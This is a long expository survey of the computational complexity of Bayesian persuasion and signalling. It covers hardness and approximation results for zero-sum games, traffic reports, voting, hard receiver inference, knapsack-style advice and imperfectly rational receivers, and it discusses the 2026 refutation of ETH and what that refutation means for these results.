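Suppose the graph has ten million nodes, and each pair is connected with probability 1/2. It also contains enough planted cliques, each a group of 1,000 fully connected nodes, to cover most of the graph. Let $\rho=100$. A sender who knows the cliques can announce which one contains $\theta$. The attacker then picks a random node from that clique and gets at least $1-1/1000-200/1000$, or about 0.8. The attacker gets about 0.5 if the sender reveals nothing, and −99 if the sender reveals $\theta$, because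 the defender then picks it too. Cliques that arise by chance have only about 40 nodes, so announcing one of those also gives the attacker a negative payoff.

A scheme that earns close to 0.8 must therefore use signals that overlap heavily with the hidden cliques, and Dughmi gives an algorithm that recovers many of the cliques from such a scheme. Designing the signal quickly would thus make it possible to find planted cliques quickly, which the planted clique assumption rules out for clique sizes between about $\log^2 n$ and $\sqrt n$.

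The usual assumption concerns a graph with one hidden clique, but the game needs many. Dughmi closes this gap by proving that recovering a constant fraction of many hidden cliques is no easier than recovering one. It is easy to detect that a graph contains many hidden cliques, because they add a noticeable number of connections, but knowing this does not help to find them.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

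Under the planted clique assumption, this proof rules out an FPTAS but not a PTAS. The penalty $\rho$ has to grow roughly like $\log^2 n$ to make small groups unattractive. Approximation errors are measured with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, which shrinks the gap between good and bad schemes to about $1/\log^2 n$. An FPTAS could detect a gap of that size in polynomial time, but a PTAS only has to be fast for a fixed error. Dughmi rules out a constant error only for games in which one player has too many strategies to list.

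Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, improve both parts of this result. They rule out an FPTAS assuming P ≠ NP, which is a more standard assumption than the earlier conjecture about random graphs. They also rule out a PTAS for games written out in full, but this proof still relies on the planted clique assumption.

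Their NP-hardness proof works with a single posterior instead of a whole scheme. Put a price $w_\omega$ on each state, and look for the posterior that maximises

$$\mathrm{val}(\mu)-\sum_\omega w_\omega\,\mu_\omega$$

This is the dual of the signalling problem. In the picture from the first section, the prices describe a flat surface, and the task is to find where the sender's payoff rises furthest above it. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that an FPTAS for designing signals would give an FPTAS for this dual problem, and that the dual problem has none unless P = NP.

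The proof that rules out a PTAS replaces the attacker and defender with a different game, which forces the sender and the first player to spread their probabilities over about $\log n$ nodes without using large payoffs. The gap between good and bad schemes then stays constant as the graph grows. But each signal reveals much less about a hidden clique, so the proof also has to show that an overlap of about $\log n$ nodes is enough to recover the rest of the clique.

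They did not expect to prove the same thing from P ≠ NP, because Cheng and other colleagues had already found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for any fixed error. The algorithm relies on sampling $s$ states from a posterior and forming a new posterior that gives each draw a weight of $1/s$. These new posteriors average to the old one, so the sender can use them in its place. If the players have $r$ and $c$ strategies, then with $s$ of order $\log(rc)/\varepsilon^2$ every expected payoff is very likely to stay within $\varepsilon$ of its old value, and so is the value of the game. With $M$ states there are at most $M^s$ such posteriors, and a linear program finds the best way to combine them. Because $s$ grows only logarithmically, the running time is quasi-polynomial. If a PTAS were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which few complexity theorists believe.

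In *Honest Signaling in Zero-Sum Games Is Hard, and Lying Is Even Harder*, Aviad Rubinstein independently proves that getting within some constant error of the optimum takes quasi-polynomial time if ETH holds, so this algorithm is close to the best possible under that hypothesis. Bhaskar and colleagues call his result orthogonal to theirs because neither ETH nor the planted clique assumption was known to imply the other. Rubinstein also proves that it is NP-hard to get within every constant factor of the optimum, as opposed to a constant difference.

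The sender's problem is harder still if the sender cares about the players' actions as well as their payoffs. Bhaskar and colleagues show that obtaining a PTAS is then NP-hard. The quasi-polynomial algorithm can handle such goals only if the players accept an approximate equilibrium.

### Traffic reports

Full disclosure can be the best practical choice. Bhaskar and colleagues consider a sender who knows the condition of a road network and wants to minimise average travel time. Each driver takes the fastest route given the public report, ignoring the congestion this causes. When delays grow linearly with traffic, it is NP-hard to find a scheme that is guaranteed to come within any factor smaller than 4/3 of the best.

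A traffic service that publishes everything it knows keeps total travel time within a factor of 4/3 of the best signalling scheme. Earlier work on selfish routing had shown that when drivers know the delays, their total travel time is at most a third more than if a planner assigned every route. This bound holds in each state, and no signalling scheme can beat the planner. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better ratio in the worst case, though another scheme may do better on a particular network.

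### Persuading voters

Voting clearly shows the contrast between public and private signals. Suppose three judges decide by majority, each with the same prior and payoffs as the judge in the prosecutor example. With one public report, the prosecutor convicts 60% of defendants, as before. With private reports, the prosecutor can send "guilty" to all three judges when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor sends "guilty" to two randomly chosen judges with probability 9/14, and to none otherwise. Each judge then sees "guilty" for $9/14\times 2/3=3/7$ of innocent defendants, the same rate as in the original scheme, so a judge who sees "guilty" still votes to convict. The conviction rate rises to $0.3+0.7\times 9/14=75\%$.

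This works only if each judge cares about casting the right vote and not about the verdict. A judge who cared about the verdict would notice that her vote decides the case only when the other two disagree, which happens only for innocent defendants, so she would vote to acquit. Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko rule out this reasoning by assuming that each voter's payoff depends only on the state and her own vote, and most of the computational work on voting uses their model.

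In that model, private persuasion is tractable even when voters differ. For each state, the sender needs to know the probability that exactly $j$ voters hear "vote yes", and how likely each voter is to be among them. Any set of probabilities between 0 and 1, one for each voter, that adds up to $j$ describes some random group of exactly $j$ voters. A linear program of polynomial size, with a separate obedience constraint for each voter, can therefore find the best scheme.

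A public signal ties these constraints together. Let $d_i(\omega)$ be voter $i$'s gain from voting yes instead of no in state $\omega$. After a public signal with posterior $\mu$, she votes yes if

$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,d_i(\omega)\ge 0$$

The sender wants posteriors that satisfy many of these inequalities at once. Finding the largest set of linear inequalities that can all hold together is NP-hard. Dughmi and Xu prove in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2017) that securing any constant fraction of the best expected number of yes votes with public signals is also NP-hard. Matteo Castiglioni, Andrea Celli and Nicola Gatti prove a stronger result in *Persuading Voters* (2020) for a sender who needs at least $k$ votes. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction, however small, of the best chance of winning.

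These theorems hold only when there are many states as well as many voters. With two states, a posterior is a number between 0 and 1, and each voter has at most one threshold where she changes her vote. The thresholds of a hundred voters divide that range into at most 101 intervals, which the sender can check one by one.

The theorems also assume that voters disobey a recommendation whenever another vote is even slightly better for them. The previous section showed that a little tolerance makes a hard problem easy for a single receiver, but it helps less here. In *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2023), Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti assume that voters follow any recommendation within $\varepsilon$ of their best choice and that the sender accepts a small loss. The sampling argument from zero-sum games then gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm, because a few random draws from a posterior preserve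 almost every voter's expected gain to within $\varepsilon$. They prove that, under ETH, no algorithm can do much better, even in an election where the sender only needs $k$ votes.

### After the refutation of ETH

Rubinstein's quasi-polynomial bound and this last voting theorem both assume ETH, which has been refuted. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic and OpenAI each checked their results in the proof assistant Lean. Mathematicians soon simplified the argument. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) describes a version by Shiva Kintali that solves 3-SAT in about $2^{\varepsilon n}$ time for every fixed $\varepsilon>0$. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation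 of ETH*.

| Public signalling problem | What the theorem rules out | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum game | FPTAS (Dughmi) | Planted clique | Superseded by the next row |
| Zero-sum game | FPTAS (Bhaskar and colleagues) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Zero-sum game | PTAS (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Planted clique | Unaffected |
| Zero-sum game | Anything much faster than quasi-polynomial time, for a small fixed error (Rubinstein) | ETH | Premise false |
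| Road network | Any factor below 4/3 (Bhaskar and colleagues) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Election, exactly persuasive scheme | Any guaranteed fraction of the best chance of winning (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Election, nearly persuasive scheme | Anything much faster than quasi-polynomial time (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti) | ETH | Premise false |

The refutation does not itself give a faster way to design signals. Computational Complexity makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem. Rewriting that problem as a 3-SAT formula adds so many variables that the new algorithm saves no time.

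A weaker assumption could probably replace ETH in both theorems, though the argument for this is a rough calculation and not a published theorem. Reductions of this kind typically divide the $n$ variables of a 3-SAT formula into about $\sqrt n$ blocks of about $\sqrt n$ variables each. Each strategy or state in the constructed game then represents one way of setting a whole block, and there are about $2^{\sqrt n}$ of these. The game therefore has size $S\approx 2^{\sqrt n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The theorems also suggest this size, because a lower bound of $2^{cn}$ for 3-SAT becomes one of about $S^{\log S}$ for signalling only if $\log S$ is about $\sqrt n$.

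Now suppose that some algorithm designs near-optimal signals in polynomial time, $S^C$. Applied to these games, it would solve 3-SAT in about $2^{C\sqrt n}$ time. OpenAI's algorithm is nowhere near that fast. Its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent is only slightly smaller than $n$. If $n=2^{100}$ and the hidden constant is 1, the exponent is about $0.66\,n$, or $8\times10^{29}$, while $\sqrt n$ is about $10^{15}$.

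Assuming that 3-SAT takes at least $2^{n^c}$ time for some $c$ greater than 1/2 would therefore be enough to rule out polynomial-time signalling. The new algorithm is consistent with this assumption for every $c$ below 1. The same calculation gives a lower bound of about $S^{(\log S)^{2c-1}}$ on the time needed for signalling. With $c=0.9$ this bound is $S^{(\log S)^{0.8}}$, which is still more than polynomial, and it approaches the original bound as $c$ approaches 1.

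The weaker assumption would have to be stated for sparse formulas, whose number of clauses is roughly proportional to the number of variables, because the reductions work on those. ETH does not need this restriction, because a standard procedure breaks any formula into sparse ones in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ time. That is already longer than $2^{n^c}$, so the procedure cannot be used with the weaker assumption. This assumption would also be a new conjecture, with much less history behind it than ETH had.

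For zero-sum games, the planted clique assumption is a separate reason to think that no PTAS exists. The assumption appears to still stand after the autumn of 2026, and the refutation of ETH does not bear on it directly. Researchers already knew a quasi-polynomial algorithm for finding planted cliques, and the open question is whether a polynomial one exists for cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$. But the assumption is a weaker basis than P ≠ NP. It concerns typical random graphs rather than the worst case, and its main support, as with ETH before its refutation, is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm.

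The results that assume P ≠ NP are the most secure. P ≠ NP remains unproved, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved its algebraic counterpart, Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is that the permanent, a relative of the determinant, has no polynomial-size, formula-like circuit built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that complexity theorists have regarded this as an easier first step toward P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

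## When the receiver's own decision is hard to compute

The hardness results in the previous two sections concern the sender, in models where receivers update and choose without computational effort. A real receiver has to compute the posterior after seeing the signal and then find the best action under it.

### Compact descriptions of the world

Updating is easy if the receiver has a table that lists the probability of every state and of every signal in each state. But, as with the investor's thirty stocks, the table can be far too long to write out. A Bayesian network avoids the table by specifying how each fact depends on a few others. With thirty yes-or-no facts that each depend on at most three others, 240 probabilities are enough to determine the probability of every combination of facts.

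The receiver still has to calculate probabilities from this description. To find the probability of one fact given another, she may have to add up the probabilities of all 268 million combinations of the other 28 facts. Sometimes she can avoid this. For instance, the investor's stocks are independent, so news about one doesn't change the probabilities for the others.

No fast method is known for the general case, because a network can encode a logical formula. Some facts are coin flips that set the formula's variables, others record whether each clause is true, and each fact in a final chain records whether all the clauses so far are true. The last fact in the chain has a positive probability of being true only if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. Liu traces this line of work to Gregory Cooper, who showed in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, and to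 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby, who showed in 1993 that approximate inference can be just as hard.

### Interpreting a known program

Liu's theorem from the first section shows that updating can be hard even in a tiny decision problem. The states, actions, prior and payoffs are fixed. Only the signal and the program that generates it vary, and the receiver has the program's full description.

The proof places the posterior close to the point where the receiver is indifferent. For the judge in the prosecutor example, take the posteriors 0.49 and 0.51. Liu's construction gives a program that draws a random setting of a formula's variables and produces a signal with the posterior

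$$\mu = 0.49\,(1-z)+0.51\,z$$

where $z$ is the share of settings that satisfy the formula. The author of the program does not need to know $z$. But the judge should convict if $z$ is above 1/2 and acquit if it is below, so a judge who always chose correctly could also tell whether most settings satisfy the formula.

The theorem assumes P ≠ PP, where PP is the class of problems of which this majority question is typical. This assumption is weaker than P ≠ NP because PP contains NP. The refutation of ETH does not affect the assumption, because the counting algorithm from Anthropic takes far more than polynomial time.

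A judge who errs at a posterior of 0.49 loses very little, so this proof does not rule out a nearly optimal procedure. Liu uses other constructions to rule out most such procedures. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, a correct verdict is worth 1, and a wrong one is worth 0.1 rather than 0 because Liu's payoffs are positive. The limits for the judge are then as follows.

| What the judge wants | What a fast procedure can guarantee | Assumption |
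|---|---|---|
| The best verdict after every signal | Not possible | P ≠ PP |
| A fixed share of the best payoff after every signal | 0.1 with a fixed verdict; 0.55 by tossing a coin | P ≠ NP, or a slightly stronger version for coin tosses |
| A fixed share of the best average payoff | 0.73, by always acquitting | BPP ≠ SZK |
| The same, with high probability, when there are few possible signals | Any share below 1, by sampling | None |

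In the first three rows, the judge cannot do better than ignoring the signal. The assumption BPP ≠ SZK, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, implies that no fast randomised algorithm can tell whether two programs print random strings from nearly the same distribution or from almost entirely different ones. Several cryptographic systems depend on problems of this kind being hard.

The last row depends heavily on the number of signals. With two possible signals, Liu's bound implies that about 5,800 simulated runs per state give the judge 95% of the best average payoff, with 99% confidence. If the signal can be any string of 30 bits, the same bound requires about 650 billion runs per state.

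### Learning from other people's opinions

A receiver may also learn from other people's conclusions. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, study people in a network who want to know whether some claim is true. Each may receive a private signal. In every round, they tell their neighbours which answer they think is more likely, then update their beliefs. Everyone is honest and rational, and knows the network and how reliable each signal is.

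The first two announcements are easy to compute. A person's first announcement reveals their private signal, so to make the second, each listener only has to add up the evidence from their neighbours. After that, the neighbours' opinions are no longer independent, because they may have heard from the same people. The listener then has to consider which patterns of private signals could have produced what they heard, including the signals of people they may never hear from directly.

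Hązła and colleagues prove that computing the third announcement is already NP-hard, and that computing later ones is PSPACE-hard. The problem is hard even when the decision is not a close call, since in their construction the correct posterior is extremely near either 0 or 1, and it is PSPACE-hard to tell which.

They connect this to a theorem of Robert Aumann, which implies that rational people with a common prior cannot knowingly continue to disagree. One reason honest people do disagree may be that the calculations needed for agreement are intractable, though the theorem itself does not establish this. This explanation also depends on the form of the evidence. In a related model where the signals are normally distributed and people announce their exact beliefs, the calculations take polynomial time.

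### Combinations of items

A receiver can have a huge number of possible actions and still find the best one easily once she has a posterior. Fujii and Sakaue consider receivers who choose a set of items, such as a limited number of stocks, one committee member from each of several groups, or power lines that connect every customer. An investor who picks 10 of 50 stocks has over 10 billion possible portfolios. But if her payoff is the sum of the returns, she only has to rank the stocks by expected return and take the top ten. A similar greedy rule works for the committee and the power lines.

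The sender's problem is still as hard to approximate in all these cases as it is for routes through a network. The reason is clearest when the receiver chooses one item from each of many pairs. Every choice depends on the same posterior, so this receiver is equivalent to a group of voters who all see one public signal.

The sender's problem becomes tractable if the number of states is fixed, under a mild condition on the payoffs. With two states, each pair of stocks swaps places in the investor's ranking at most once as her posterior moves from 0 to 1. For 50 stocks, the ranking therefore changes at most 1,225 times, so the sender has at most 1,226 portfolios to consider. The method fails for routes through a network, because even with two states the number of routes that could be shortest can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

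### Receivers who plan ahead

A receiver who acts repeatedly has to consider how each action affects her later options. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a general model that includes a sender who sees the state at every step and a receiver who wants to maximize her total payoff over a fixed number of steps. If the receiver does not see the state, her planning problem is hard even without a sender. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning while the state changes unseen is PSPACE-hard.

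The receiver's difficulty makes the sender's problem hard too. If their interests are exactly opposed, the sender should reveal nothing, because the receiver could ignore any signal that made her worse off. The sender's best payoff is then the negative of the most the receiver can earn by planning without signals, so this payoff is PSPACE-hard to compute.

The best scheme in that case is trivial, even though its value is hard to compute. Gan and colleagues therefore add an example in which the scheme itself is hard to find. The receiver first chooses between two games. In one, she plans blind and the sender gets nothing. In the other, she guesses the result of a coin toss, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. The sender sees the coin and can give her a hint. If the hint is right with probability $(1+x)/2$, her expected payoff is $x$ and the sender gets $1-x$. The sender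 wants the least helpful hint that still attracts her to the coin game, and finding it requires knowing what she could earn by planning blind.

The problem becomes much easier under "hindsight observability", where at the end of each step both parties learn the state and everything that happened. Gan and colleagues then work backwards from the last step, approximating at each step the set of payoff pairs the sender can still achieve for the two parties. This gives a scheme that the receiver has no reason to disobey and that is within $\varepsilon$ of the sender's optimum, in time polynomial in the size of the model, the number of steps and $1/\varepsilon$. The problem remains PSPACE-hard if only the sender sees the history.

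Advice to a far-sighted receiver may also have to depend on the past. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) proves that a sender can do worse by basing recommendations only on the current situation. If the receiver passed up a good opportunity earlier on the sender's advice, the sender may have to compensate her later. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes an earlier scheme in which the sender stops providing information once the receiver disobeys. To decide whether to follow one recommendation, the receiver must then estimate the value of all the advice she would lose by disobeying.

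### A committee with a budget

The greedy rule for choosing stocks can fail when the items have different costs. Suppose a committee has a budget of 10 to spend on these projects:

| Project | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 if sound, 6 if not |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

Project A is sound with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 7.8. Without advice, the committee should fund B and C, for a total of 13. An adviser knows whether A is sound and wants the committee to fund it either way.

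The adviser's best scheme has the same form as the prosecutor's. The adviser recommends A and D whenever A is sound, and with probability 3/7 when it is not. Otherwise the adviser recommends B and C. When the recommendation is A and D, project A is sound with probability 1/2 and has an expected value of 9. The expected value of the recommended set is 13, the same as B and C, so the committee follows the advice and funds A 60% of the time.

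The committee only has to read the advice to follow it, but to know that following it is best, the committee has to compute A's expected value from the announced scheme and confirm that none of the nine affordable sets, including the empty one, is worth more than 13. This is easy with four projects, but with sixty there are about $10^{18}$ sets, which would take a computer 36 years to check at a billion per second.

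This is the knapsack problem, and deciding whether a proposed set is the best one is NP-hard. Anyone who finds a better set can easily expose bad advice by showing that set to the committee, which only has to add up the costs and values. In general, there is no equally short way to prove that no better set exists.

The committee might settle for a partial check, such as trying to replace one project at a time. The adviser could then recommend A and D every time. That set would be worth 11.8, and the only affordable replacements, B or C in place of A, would lower the total to 11 or 10. The committee would therefore always fund A. It would do better without an adviser by funding projects in order of value per unit of cost, which selects B and C.

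### Following advice without checking it

Recommendations are especially useful to a receiver with limited computing power, because she does not have to search for the best action herself. The revelation principle lets the sender use recommendations alone, but the receiver cannot use it to check whether a particular scheme is persuasive. She has to trust the sender or an auditor, or solve the problem that the recommendation was supposed to solve for her.

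If the receiver uses shortcuts, replacing detailed signals with recommendations can also change what she does. Suppose the adviser tells the committee that A is unsound. Starting from A and D, the committee can improve the total by replacing A with B, and again by replacing D with C. These swaps give the best set, and the committee finds them with the same partial check that led it to accept the bad recommendation.

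The revelation principle can fail altogether when communication is limited. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, give an example with two players who each hold a long string of bits. The strings are either identical or match in at most $k$ places, and the players must say which, while sending fewer than $k+2$ bits each. A mediator can tell them the answer after seeing the first $k+1$ bits of each string. Under the principle, they would report their whole strings, which would exceed the limit. Ordinary persuasion avoids this problem because the receiver reports nothing, but it could arise with the menus from the section on a single receiver, where she must report her type.

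Halpern and Pass also subtract the effort of looking for a better strategy from the receiver's payoff, so a rational receiver may follow advice that she knows could be slightly wrong. Suppose searching for a better set lowers the committee's payoff by 0.6. The adviser can then recommend A and D as long as they are worth at least 12.4, which requires A to be sound with probability at least 0.4. The committee funds A 75% of the time instead of 60%.

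High stakes can have the opposite effect and make a receiver reject good advice. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a player wins \$2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses \$1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets \$1 for declining to answer. If testing the number takes too much computation, declining is sensible. The player should follow an adviser only if the chance of error is at most 1 in 1,002, so an adviser who is right 99.8% of the time is not reliable enough.

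People sometimes reject good advice even when it is easy to check. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) gave 1,408 people 18-item knapsack problems and three minutes to solve each one. Some participants saw a set recommended by a machine-learning model, with its total value shown next to that of their own set. They could have submitted whichever was worth more, but some submitted sets worth less than the recommended one. Participants who departed from the recommendation were more likely to submit a worse set when the model was better.

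The experiment gives less support to the worry that people follow bad advice. Participants without recommendations achieved 90.9% of the best possible value on average. Those advised by the weakest model achieved 89.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference, even though the model's own sets achieved only about 72%. The participants knew the value of every item, and the recommendations were not meant to mislead them. The experiment therefore tests the difficulty of choosing without the added difficulty of interpreting a signal from a sender with its own interests.

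A receiver can also evaluate the adviser's whole scheme instead of each recommendation. Fujii and Sakaue study a weaker condition that does this, in which obeying every recommendation must give her, on average, at least as much as the best action under her prior. Their example is an investor choosing between buying a managed fund and building her own portfolio. In the committee's case, suppose the adviser always recommends A when it is sound, and recommends it with probability $y$ when it is not. The committee's average payoff from obeying is $13.9-2.1y$, which is at least 13 only if $y\le 3/7$, so the condition rules out the scheme that always recommends A.

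The committee needs to solve only one knapsack problem to apply this test, and can do so before any advice arrives. In general, though, a sender can satisfy the condition by offsetting bad recommendations with good ones. The condition therefore suits receivers who must decide in advance whether to delegate, but not those who can reconsider after each recommendation.

### How often the hard cases arise

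Worst-case hardness may rarely matter in practice. A knapsack problem is difficult only when its numbers are large and awkward. If sixty projects have costs in whole thousands and the budget is ten million, the standard method of dynamic programming finds the best set by filling in a table with about 600,000 entries. Participants in the experiment by Sühr and colleagues also did well without help, whereas filling the knapsack at random achieves only about 60% of the best value.

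Many signals are likewise easy to interpret, and nobody has yet measured how often hard cases arise in economically realistic settings.

However, the sender chooses the scheme, so the difficulty of a receiver's problem is not always due to chance. Liu's results imply that every fast method of interpreting signals does badly on the signals from some program. They do not show that a sender could find such a program and profit from it, or that a sender could make a signal harder to interpret without changing the information it contains. A later section on hidden information discusses the second possibility.

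## Receivers who choose imperfectly or update beliefs wrongly

The prosecutor's best scheme leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a "guilty" report, so a tiny error in her reasoning can lead her to acquit everyone. Receivers who rely on shortcuts will make such errors. They may settle for a nearly best action, choose partly at random, or misjudge what a signal implies. The sender's best scheme and the difficulty of computing it differ in each case.

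### Actions that are nearly best

In the simplest model, the receiver may choose any action whose expected payoff is within $\delta$ of the best. If $u(a,\mu)$ is her expected payoff from action $a$ at posterior $\mu$, these actions form the set

$$BR_\delta(\mu)=\Bigl\{a:\ u(a,\mu)>\max_{a'}u(a',\mu)-\delta\Bigr\}$$

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, assume that the receiver picks whichever of her nearly optimal actions is worst for the sender. She need not be hostile for this assumption to be useful, because it gives the sender a guarantee that holds whichever of these actions she picks. It also covers small errors in the sender's estimate of her prior or payoffs. The receiver's tolerance for slightly suboptimal actions hurts the sender here, whereas it helped the sender in Dughmi and Xu's sampling algorithm.

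Suppose the judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and may acquit whenever convicting would raise the expected payoff by at most 0.1. At a posterior $\mu$ of guilt, convicting raises it by $2\mu-1$, so the prosecutor can count on a conviction only if the posterior exceeds 0.55. The posteriors must still average to 0.3, which limits convictions to just under $0.3/0.55=6/11$, or about 54.5%, compared with 60% before. The investigation now reports "guilty" for about 35% of innocent defendants instead of 43%.

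The revelation principle also fails. Merging two signals that have the same best action keeps that action best, but it can bring other actions within $\delta$ of it. Yang and Zhang's example can be read as a medical case. A patient usually has disease 0 or disease 1, with almost equal probability, but very rarely has a third disease that no drug treats. Drug 0 cures disease 0 and drug 1 cures disease 1. Doctor and patient both get 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, and $\delta=1$.

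A patient who is certain that she has disease 0 will take drug 0, because the other drug is worse by 1. If she has any doubt, the difference drops below 1 and she may take the wrong drug. The doctor therefore has to reveal the disease exactly, which takes three signals even though the patient has only two actions. With two signals, the rare disease has to share a signal with one of the others, and the doctor cannot guarantee a cure for anyone who gets that signal. The guaranteed payoff drops from almost 1 to almost 1/2. The example is extreme, since the patient's tolerance for loss is as large as the most she can lose.

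Yang and Zhang replace recommendations with more detailed labels. Each signal's label lists the best action and every action within $\delta$ of it, and merging two signals with the same label leaves that label unchanged. A linear program over these labels finds the exact optimum. There can be $n2^{n-1}$ labels for $n$ actions, or 5,120 for ten actions and about 16 billion for thirty, so the method is efficient only when there are few actions.

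The approach also works when there are many actions but few states, because most labels then never occur. Each comparison between two actions divides the space of beliefs along a plane, and in a fixed number of dimensions these planes create only polynomially many regions. The algorithm starts from the label that applies at the prior and moves to neighbouring labels, changing one action at a time, until it has found every label that occurs.

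With many states and many actions, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. The proof uses a version of the subset sum problem, which asks whether, given $n$ integers that add up to zero, some half of them also add up to zero. Each integer becomes an equally likely state. One group of actions hurts the sender if any state has a posterior above $2/n$, and another hurts the sender if any state still possible has a posterior below $2/n$. To avoid both, a signal must leave exactly $n/2$ states possible, all equally likely. Two further actions hurt the sender unless the integers for those states add up to zero. The sender can therefore guarantee a payoff of 1/2 only if such a half exists.

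An approximate optimum is easier to find. Yang and Zhang give a quasi-polynomial-time approximation scheme (QPTAS) based on the same sampling idea as the algorithms for zero-sum games. They approximate only the sender's payoffs and keep the receiver's comparisons exact, because a small error there could add a harmful action to the set of actions she might choose.

### Making an ordinary scheme robust

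A sender can avoid most of this computation by adjusting the scheme for a fully rational receiver. In Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, the sender follows the original scheme $\pi$ with probability $1-\lambda$ and otherwise recommends $a_\omega$, the action that is best for the receiver in the true state:

$$\pi'(a\mid\omega)=(1-\lambda)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)+\lambda\,\mathbf 1[a=a_\omega]$$

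The honest advice makes every recommendation strictly better than the alternatives. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it costs the sender at most $\lambda$. Let $\mu_{\min}$ be the prior probability of the least likely state, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. Chen and Lin prove that the sender can guarantee the ordinary optimum minus

$$\frac{\delta}{\mu_{\min}\,\Delta}$$

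as long as this ratio is below 1. For the judge it is $0.1/(0.3\times 1)=1/3$, but the actual loss is much smaller. A $\lambda$ just above 2/11 raises the posterior above 0.55 and costs the prosecutor about 5.5 percentage points.

The same ratio limits the sender's gain when the receiver's mistakes favour the sender. A judge who convicts whenever conviction is at most 0.1 worse than acquittal needs a posterior of only 0.45, so the sender can achieve a conviction rate of 67%.

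Both bounds require that every state has a unique best action and that every action is uniquely best in some state. Without this condition, the sender's payoff can fall to 0. Chen and Lin give an example with two equally likely states in which the receiver gets 1 for choosing $a_2$ in state 2 and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 if the receiver chooses $a_1$ in state 1 and 0 otherwise. Under full disclosure, the sender gets 1/2 if the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. But $a_1$ is never strictly better for the receiver, who can therefore always choose $a_2$, which gives the sender 0.

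*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) studies when arbitrarily small uncertainty about the receiver's payoffs matters. In its example, a job candidate is qualified with probability 1/2. The recruiter can reject the candidate (worth 0 to the candidate), offer a short contract (0.1) or offer a long one (1). If the recruiter values both contracts equally for a qualified candidate and breaks ties in the candidate's favour, full disclosure earns the candidate 0.5. If the recruiter prefers the short contract even slightly, offering the long one is never a best response, and the best scheme earns the candidate only about 0.07.

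Such cases are exceptional, because for almost all payoffs, a slight change in the receiver's payoffs changes the sender's best achievable payoff only slightly. Gradwohl and colleagues also prove that this holds if and only if the result does not depend on how the receiver breaks ties. The prosecutor's problem is robust in this sense, because a slightly more honest scheme works almost as well as the original.

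### Noisy choices

In the quantal response model, the receiver may choose any action but is more likely to choose a better one. The usual version is the logit rule:

$$\Pr(a\mid\mu)=\frac{e^{\beta u(a,\mu)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta u(a',\mu)}}$$

A receiver with rationality parameter $\beta$ chooses at random if $\beta=0$ and approaches full rationality as $\beta$ grows. A judge with $\beta=10$ convicts 12% of the time when her posterior probability of guilt is 0.4, half the time when it is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 0.6.

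Under the prosecutor's original scheme, this judge convicts only 30% of defendants, because a "guilty" report brings the posterior to 0.5 and she then convicts half the time. Full disclosure does equally well for every $\beta$. If $w$ is the probability that she convicts a defendant she knows to be innocent, it is also the probability that she acquits one she knows to be guilty, and both schemes have a conviction rate of $0.3+0.4w$. For $\beta=10$, the best scheme raises the posterior after a "guilty" report to about 0.62, and she convicts 44% of defendants.

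Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, show that the best scheme is what they call a censorship scheme when the receiver has two actions and the sender cares only about which one the receiver takes. The sender ranks the states by how strongly they favour the desired action, combines the most favourable ones into a single signal and reveals every other state exactly. One state at the boundary may be split between the two groups.

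A fully rational receiver declines in all the unfavourable states whether the sender reveals them or combines them into one signal, but this choice affects how often a noisy receiver acts. Suppose that acting would cost her 0.1 in one unfavourable state and 0.9 in another that is equally likely. If $\beta=10$ and she knows the state, she acts 27% of the time in the first and almost never in the second, for an average of 13%. If she cannot tell them apart, her expected cost is 0.5 and she acts less than 1% of the time. With $m$ states, combining all the unfavourable ones can reduce the sender's payoff to order $1/m$ of the optimum.

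Without knowing $\beta$, the sender can use the censorship scheme that works best against a fully rational receiver and get at least half of what they could get by knowing $\beta$. If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, no single scheme guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimum for every $\beta$, even with two states. Even if the sender knows $\beta$, censorship schemes can be worse than the optimum by a factor of order $m$.

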